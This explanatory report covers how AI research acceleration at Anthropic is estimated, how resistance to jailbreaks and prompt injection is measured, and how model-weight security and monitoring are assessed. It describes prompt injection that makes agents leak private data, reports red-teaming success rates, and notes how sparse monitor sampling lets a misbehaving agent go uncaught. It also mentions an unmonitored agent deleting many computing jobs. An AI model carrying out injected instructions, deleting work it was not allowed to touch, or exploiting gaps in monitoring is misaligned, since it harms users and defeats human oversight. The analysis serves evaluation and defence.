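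It isn't clear what people mean when they choose "12 times as productive". One researcher told METR that Anthropic finds promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Someone who tries ten ideas instead of one may feel ten times as productive, but would probably have started with the most promising idea anyway. Another interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

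*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests a stricter way to interpret such answers. Redwood asks whether Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having all its technical staff work four times as fast without them, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was already worth that much, and said it would expect powerful AI much sooner if it came to believe this. Survey questions in this form would probably get lower answers, which would be easier to compare with the company's actual pace.

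### Computing a change of pace

Anthropic also tracks the output of its research with AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. To measure acceleration, an analyst fits one line to the scores before a given date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The scores below are invented, and month 0 is when the pace may have changed.

| Month | −18 | −12 | −6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
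|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 137 | 152 | 159 | 166 |

Up to month 0, the scores rise by exactly 20 points a year. The later scores don't lie on a straight line, so the analyst uses the line with the smallest squared errors. If t is the time in years, y the score, and t̄ and ȳ their averages, its slope is:

Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

For the five models from month 0 to month 12, this gives 23.5 / 0.625, or 37.6 points a year. The ratio of the slopes is 37.6 / 20, so progress appears to have become about 1.9 times as fast.

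Suppose the month-6 model was much larger than its predecessors and later models stayed that size. The score rose by 15 points in the quarter when the company introduced the larger size and by 7 in each of the other three. If the analyst treats the extra 8 points as a one-off gain from size, the same eight scores give a later slope of 28 points a year and a ratio of 1.4.

The effect of a single large model depends on where it falls in the period. If only the last model had gained 8 points from its size, the ratio would be about 1.7. If only the month-6 model had, the ratio would still be 1.4, because an unusually high score in the middle of the period raises the line without making it steeper. More data would eventually distinguish the two readings of the table. At month 18, the single line predicts a score of about 186, while a one-off jump followed by steady growth predicts 180.

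### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to quotations in thezvi's article. The system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the assessment, had given 1.5 or more, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, which didn't include the newest unreleased models, had given 1.7. These rising estimates don't necessarily mean that the acceleration itself was increasing, since each new model also adds data about the same period.

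The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because the newest models are at the top of the scale, where the benchmark has few harder tasks to show how far apart they are. An assumption that stretches this part of the scale raises the recent slope but hardly changes the earlier one.

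METR's overall judgement also drew on data that the public can't see, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the evidence.

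METR says its estimate could be too high because the index focuses on tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress further. The index may also miss some gains. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster, even though models now solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

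When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, so a slow start makes its recent progress look more impressive. The other is that Anthropic tuned its models less to the benchmarks than other developers did, so comparing their scores would be misleading.

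METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, then made a subjective estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It stressed the uncertainty and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the rate of progress, not its share of the research. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the 1.0 increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate, so the speed-up from AI would be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7.

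On METR's central figures, Anthropic's pace is twice what it was in the past, but less than twice what it would be without AI. With the same 80% share, a total acceleration of 1.3 would imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.2, and a total of 3 would imply about 2.1. All these figures somewhat understate the speed-up relative to a company that uses no AI, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from Claude in the earlier period.

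The case for AI as the main cause of the acceleration rests partly on timing. Rodriguez points out that it began in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. But dprkay argues that there should be a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its help showing up in later models, so an immediate acceleration suggests that something else contributed at first, as METR also believes. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

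METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as shortages of computing power, data or new algorithms. It saw no evidence of significant ones, but said it was not confident in this conclusion. Its understanding also changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### One large model or faster research?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the most direct alternative to the doubling. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, the scores suggest that progress became only about 1.4 times as fast. This matches METR's ratio for all developers, but the calculations are different, so the match doesn't independently confirm either figure.

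Ord's point is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because Anthropic's compute could have grown steadily while the company put an unusually large share of the increase into one new model. In that case, it makes sense to remove the jump when estimating the current pace of research. But the earlier trend may also contain jumps from larger models, and removing only the latest one would bias the ratio downwards. A fair comparison would adjust every model for its training compute, which again requires the company's data.

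Brinsa writes that the unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. dprkay, who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different selections of models, agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. So the public scores are compatible with anything from a moderate acceleration to a doubling.

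Rodriguez thinks Ord's point about the scores is fair, but she cites a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. He points out that the scores were the only part of the analysis Anthropic didn't redact, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR also said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good reason not to treat 1.4 as a correction of METR's overall judgement, but readers have to trust evidence they can't examine. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other developers. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

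Even a real doubling might have little to do with AI's help, the blogger nostalgebraist argues in a comment on the assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores also started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing. Nobody attributed that acceleration to coding agents, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate in a similar way until late 2025, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic just made the same improvement in training later.

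OpenAI's faster pace also continued after 2024, which weakens the argument that only help from AI could explain a lasting acceleration. The two companies' curves could still look alike for different reasons, and METR had interviews and internal data relevant to the cause. But the public scores can't establish the cause, so the 80% estimate depends even more on redacted evidence than the doubling does.

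### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

METR and Anthropic had already disagreed about how to judge such risks before the November assessment. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report gave inadequate evidence on automated research, though it agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected in particular to a staff survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and it criticised how the questions were framed. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in a small survey. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and other evidence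 that would give earlier warning of progress.

METR also thought acceleration got too little attention in the argument. A model that can't replace researchers may still make them much faster, so evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research didn't rule out a dangerous increase in the pace of research. Anthropic later prepared revisions to the public report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original.

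In the public version of its August report, Anthropic stated, with less confidence than before, that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

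METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair because 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and none of these measurements is nearly that precise. The public wording wasn't necessarily false, but readers could easily have concluded from it that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold.

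In its November review of the report, METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold but posed a low risk of catastrophe. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning, so that the company has stronger protections in place before faster research produces a dangerous model. Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, based on her reading of METR's assessment and the company's policy.

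Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, responded to METR's assessment the day it came out. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

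Rodriguez writes that Anthropic declared the threshold crossed in the latest filing of its share prospectus, based on both the current pace and what the company expects from its next models. Because it included its expectations, Anthropic could reach this conclusion without settling whether the present speed-up was slightly above or below 2. The company filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and again on 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

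A company can face legal liability for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it has a reason to be careful about any safety finding it reports there. Anthropic's commercial incentives are mixed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Faster research is therefore a selling point for investors, but it also calls for expensive protections under the safety policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications of crossing the threshold but had not announced what it would do.

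## How is a model's resistance to misuse measured?

A developer can still release a model that has reached a capability threshold if safeguards prevent misuse of the dangerous ability. The developer then has to measure how well those safeguards work. Safeguards usually come in layers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (programs that flag harmful content in conversations), and restrictions or bans on suspicious accounts.

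In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give help it should have refused. A universal jailbreak works for many different requests without being redesigned, which makes it especially useful for a long project. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a single harmful answer is less of a concern in biology, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps.

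In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the user's AI agent reads, for example to make the agent send out private data.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Testers use up to three versions of a model. The helpful-only version shows what an attacker could get if every safeguard failed. The trained model without its classifiers shows how much misuse the model's refusals prevent on their own, and the complete product shows what an ordinary user could get.

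Anthropic tested the helpful-only and fully trained versions of Claude Opus 5 on a simulated influence campaign. The helpful-only version was far from able to run the campaign autonomously, and the fully trained version refused. If a later model became able to run such a campaign autonomously, only a refusal would still be reassuring.

Testing a model with and without safeguards also shows how much protection they add, which can be very little. Anthropic reports that in one test of its browser agent, prompt injections succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In a later test, safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat.

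The complete product can also differ between users. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a software flaw is usable, with default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders. Test results for the default product are therefore a poor guide to what someone could do with a stolen Daybreak account.

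### The main measures

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work. Testers can calculate it per attempt or per scenario, counting a scenario as breached if any attempt succeeds. The per-scenario rate is therefore usually higher, so comparing it with a per-attempt rate is misleading.

Testers can also measure how many hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For classifiers, they measure the catch rate (the share of harmful requests the classifier blocks) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests it blocks).

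### What a 99% catch rate leaves out

In the summer of 2026, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The figure covers only one known technique, and even for that technique, the risk depends on how often people try it.

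A classifier's catch rate alone doesn't show how well it withstands repeated attempts. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. But if the classifier misses the same 1% of requests every time, repeating a blocked request never helps, and the chance of getting a randomly chosen harmful request through is still 1% after 200 attempts.

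Real results fall between these extremes. The table shows prompt-injection results for three Claude models. The results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat on Opus 4.6, and Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column gives the rate expected if attempts were independent. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models.

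| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

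The attackers' success rate rose more slowly than it would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of working, probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easier scenarios succeed early, so later attempts are mostly against those that resist everything in the test. Even so, allowing a hundred attempts rather than one raised the success rate against Opus 4.5 more than thirteenfold.

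With safeguards on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was still 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed even without safeguards. A single figure for Opus 4.6 would hide this difference.

Real attackers could also do better than these curves suggest, because they learn from their failures. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, automated attackers adjust their strategy to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

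### Hours of expert effort

AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Needing several hours would probably discourage a casual user, but it wouldn't stop a determined group.

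An attacker would probably need more hours than AISI's experts to find the same weakness, because the experts can get privileged access. When they searched for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave them helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that they could test parts of the system separately. But there are many potential attackers, and they can keep trying for months.

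The number of hours also depends on who searches and how lucky they are. Expert red-teaming is so labour-intensive that testers usually try each scenario only once, as UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains. AISI therefore can't easily tell whether a search took longer because the safeguard was stronger or because the team was unlucky.

OpenAI used both automated and human red-teaming on Astra. One part of the automated work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, not counting what the attacking models used. In OpenAI's tests, previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer led to qualifying exploits on the ExploitBench benchmark. Searches for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added countermeasures.

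Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra and were told which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which are based on how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it degrades the model's abilities, but they may have found less severe ones. It is also hard to judge how reassuring this result is because OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the organisations spent. The significance of Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" for Opus 5.5 similarly depends on how "critical" is defined and how much effort went into the search.

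### Prompt injection in recent system cards

OpenAI reports that, on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public contests, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had also used a Gray Swan benchmark for Opus 5, and its figure for Sol was 20.0%, as Schneier notes. A model's score can therefore vary noticeably with the attack set or test conditions, which makes Astra's 8.5% hard to compare with the 2.0% for Opus 5, though the fourfold gap between them is much larger than the discrepancy for Sol. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reported.

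Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker of models from different developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a 2.3% success rate within 15 attacks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are openly available. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. Gray Swan says it funds these evaluations independently and controls the findings, so developers can't choose which results appear.

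Some tests now record no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports none in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2%.

A test result can look far more precise than it is when the attempts counted aren't independent. OpenAI tested "dots", its always-on agents built on Astra, by sending them 16,600 malicious emails among harmless ones, and none succeeded. Treating the emails as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.02% per email. But the emails arrived in 100 separate runs of 166 each, and an agent that resists the first few may well resist the rest for the same reason. Counting runs instead is safer and gives an upper bound of 3% per run.

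Human testers were more successful, so the automated attacker's result of zero was partly due to its own limits. The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in how these agents asked for confirmation, which led OpenAI to change the agents' policies. According to OpenAI, the remaining attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce.

### The cost to harmless users

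A classifier could catch every harmful request by blocking everything, so a catch rate is meaningful only alongside a false-positive rate. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained model responded unsafely to 5.7% of the most severe requests with Sol and 0.2% with Astra, but it wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests with Sol and 2.2% with Astra.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found a similar trade-off with its own set of requests. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. OpenAI's figures probably differ from SecureBio's largely because the two organizations chose different requests and defined a refusal differently. SecureBio's assessment of Sol also noted that the model's answers varied in how risky they were when it didn't refuse,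 so the 17.1% of harmful requests that Astra didn't refuse is not a rate of dangerous answers.

Because most real requests are harmless, a classifier with a low false-positive rate can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

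The total number of blocks is a poor measure of protection for the same reason. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust. Both claims can be true if Anthropic removed mostly false positives, but the drop isn't evidence that the safeguards are equally robust. In the example above, the number of blocks would fall by only 1% if the classifier stopped catching harmful requests altogether.

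Developers choose where to set this balance. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of its stronger cyber abilities, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless uses. It temporarily made a similar choice for Opus 5.5 while it worked on the false positives. In agentic tests without the additional production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often of the models Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. The classifiers therefore have to catch more of the malicious requests. False positives disrupt Fable users less, because an older model answers the blocked requests.

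### Why results age

A fixed set of known attacks tends to overstate resistance, because developers can train a model against those attacks while real attackers move on to new ones. It can also exaggerate progress if the attacks were designed to beat older models. On a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol 5.8%. OpenAI cautions that attacker models generated the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so Sol's low score doesn't represent ordinary use. To check whether Astra's resistance extended beyond its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it hadn't used to generate training data.

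Tests that use old attacks also become less useful for telling models apart. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models did almost perfectly on them. One of the two used attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. According to VentureBeat, the only prompt-injection test in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 used known attacks on connectors.

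When testers update the attacks, results from different dates are no longer comparable. Anthropic's browser agent had an attack success rate of 8.0% with Opus 4.5 and 31.5% with the later Opus 4.8, both without safeguards. The increase probably reflects stronger attacks rather than a weaker model, since the rate fell with each generation in the later set of results. Developers also add classifiers, fix reported jailbreaks and change their safety margins after release, so a test can become outdated even if the model's weights stay the same.

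### When someone else has the weights

These measures of resistance to misuse apply only when the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can remove the safeguards, so the number of hours needed to find a jailbreak hardly matters to them.

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tried to fine-tune them to reach its High capability level in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that a malicious actor could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. It changed the final fine-tuning process in response to the reviews.

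Prompt-injection results remain useful after an open-weight model is released, because an honest company that hosts the model wants its defences to work. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that such a company would want to know that the model has reasonable alignment built in by default.

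## How is the security of the weights and the test environment measured?

A thief can run stolen weights without the developer's safeguards, so the weights need their own protection. That protection depends on buildings, networks, accounts and staff, and very little on the model itself, so two models stored behind the same controls are about equally hard to steal.

A developer's models may not be equally worth stealing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a rival who stole one could wipe out years of technological advantage. A malicious group could also pass an unrestricted copy on to others. Controls that are good enough for a small, cheap model can be far too weak for another model from the same developer, so the developer has to judge security separately for each one. Anthropic does this with its AI Safety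 Levels (ASL). In its February 2026 risk report, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only the baseline protections, ASL-2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 needed the stronger ASL-3.

Unreleased models may be the most valuable of all, because a rival can't pay to use them and train its own model on the answers, as it can with a released model. In August 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 outside the company. Developers also keep versions that are more dangerous than the public ones. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists helpful-only models, models fine-tuned to bring out dangerous abilities, and models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. It calls for stronger security by default for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one. Without that default, some of these models may never get stronger protection,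 because a version made for a small research project might not go through the tests that trigger it.

Weights need protection from the first checkpoint. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, Anthropic delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft first.

### RAND's five security levels

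Security is usually measured against the five levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker that a system should be able to withstand. The table paraphrases the definitions as given in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Level | What the system should withstand |
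|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professionals looking for an opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence services of major states |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The definitions don't include probabilities. A system at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, and one could "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5 does. Two assessors could therefore agree on all the facts about a company's security and still put it at different levels.

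Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report that the company's chief executive co-wrote. According to this summary, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated which attackers could manage each one. An attacker needs only one of them to work, so a company that blocks 37 very well but neglects the last is only as secure as its defence against that one. An average score across its defences would therefore be misleading.

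A company's security level can also fall without any change to its controls, because the levels depend on what attackers can do, and AI is making attackers more capable. Controls that would have stopped a crime syndicate in 2024 may not stop one using 2026 models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

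Later work has extended RAND's scale in two directions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into a draft list of requirements. It describes the attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. To withstand such an attacker, a developer would have to disconnect the network it uses for training and internal work from all outside networks. It would keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, where only approved and signed code can run. Outgoing data would also be physically limited, in a way that holds even if every other measure fails.

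The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips with the right security features. It is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it. Thiergart and colleagues leave some basic questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between data centres against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. If nobody can secure such a link, training one model across several sites might become infeasible.

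The second extension, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), adapts the framework to the methods and design know-how that make models better. It has five levels of its own and lists 44 ways to attack. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of what a competitor would want, because someone can give away an insight in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Limiting outgoing data is one of the best defences for a file of several terabytes, but it does not prevent such leaks.

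### From a list of controls to evidence

Anthropic's February risk report lists ten notable controls on its weights. For example, a second employee must approve requests for access, only approved software runs on staff devices, and people with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Outsiders can use such a list to see what the company intends to stop, and specialists can look for gaps in it. But the list doesn't show whether the controls are switched on everywhere, apply to everyone, or would stop a competent attacker.

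*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the later document, notes that Anthropic again listed ten controls but redacted caveats on six of them, without indicating which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions prevent the public from knowing which controls have caveats or what those caveats are.

A control can also be off for a long time without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers blocked nothing in its traffic with human-feedback vendors, and the setting that disabled them also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Checking only that the classifiers existed would not have revealed the problem. These classifiers protect against misuse, not theft, but a control on the weights could fail in the same way.

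Certification provides more evidence than a list of controls because an outside auditor examines them. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, the auditor tests whether the controls a company describes operated over a period of months, while ISO 27001 certifies how the company manages information security. Both are good at catching controls that are documented but not practised. Neither was designed specifically for the threat of a state trying to steal a particular file, and a company can pass with controls that would not stop such a theft. In its February report, Anthropic said only that it had tried to "broadly align" its programme with these and similar frameworks, which is weaker evidence than an auditor's findings.

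In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break in. If they reach the weights, they have proved that there is a way. If they don't, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely they were to find a way if one existed. A capability test that a model fails has the same weakness. Two weeks of work by four people who aren't allowed to bribe staff or enter buildings can rule out easy routes, but it provides little evidence about the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. A useful report would therefore include how long the testers had, what access they started with and what they were forbidden to try.

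A simple, direct measure of exposure is the number of people and systems that can reach the weights. Suppose each account with access has an independent 0.1% chance per year of being taken over by an attacker. With 1,000 such accounts, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is 63%, and with 50 it is about 5%. The count also has to include copies of the weights. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This is the right number to reduce, but outsiders can't judge the size of the reduction without the figures.

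Limits on outgoing data are the easiest control to express as a number. If the weights take up S bytes and an attacker can send out r bytes per second, copying them takes:

T = S / r

Copying out two terabytes of weights takes 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, 23 days at one megabyte per second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a scheme that would lengthen the time needed for covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years, and would help a company move from SL3 towards SL4.

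Slower copying helps mainly because it gives defenders time to notice. If they have a 5% chance of noticing each day, an attacker who needs 23 days goes unnoticed about 31% of the time. If the attacker can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the copying takes less than six days and goes unnoticed about 74% of the time. The limit also has to apply to every route out and be hard to switch off. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that Anthropic enforces its limit in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

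Time to detection is one of the most informative figures a company could publish, but it is easily confused with response time, as an incident at Anthropic shows. Contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to use models they weren't supposed to have access to, though they did not get the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of learning of it. But the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it led to Mythos Preview. The 90 minutes is a good response time, but the time to detection was several weeks, and Anthropic learned of the problem only through an outside tip.

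How much activity a company monitors limits how quickly it can detect misbehaviour. According to the blogger's account, one of Anthropic's automated monitors examined 0.2% of a category of internal traffic in which models use tools. If the monitor samples exchanges independently and recognises every bad one it sees, an agent that misbehaves in 100 exchanges has an 18% chance of being caught. Detection becomes more likely than not at 347 bad exchanges. Other categories had much better coverage, up to every completion for the most common agent software. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone.

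### Why the lack of known thefts says little

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a theft may never become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. A company that does notice may not announce it, and an intelligence service that stole weights would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

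The rule for a failed test also applies to the lack of known thefts, with the miss rate replaced by the chance that a theft would have stayed secret. If someone thought there was a 30% chance of a theft, and one in five thefts would become public, the lack of known cases should lower their estimate only to about 26%. If nine in ten would become public, it should lower their estimate to about 4%. Nobody knows what share of thefts would become public, but it is probably higher for thefts by criminals who would try to sell the weights than for thefts by states.

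The past is also a poor guide because the incentive to steal is growing. According to the blogger's account of its August report, Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as developers block easier ways to get at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly. Attackers have also broken into AI companies for other purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reached OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023.

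### What the companies claim

Of the three leading developers, Anthropic has published the most specific security claims. It says it protects ASL-3 models against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, around ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders broadly, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so the exclusion covers the people best placed to steal the weights.

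*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. That may be slightly generous for Anthropic, since SL3 covers insiders and Anthropic's own claim excludes the ones who matter most. But the essay also notes that Anthropic restricts which software can run, which is an SL4 measure. A company can be ahead of a level on some controls and behind it on others, and a single number doesn't show those differences.

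According to the blogger, Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also writes that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

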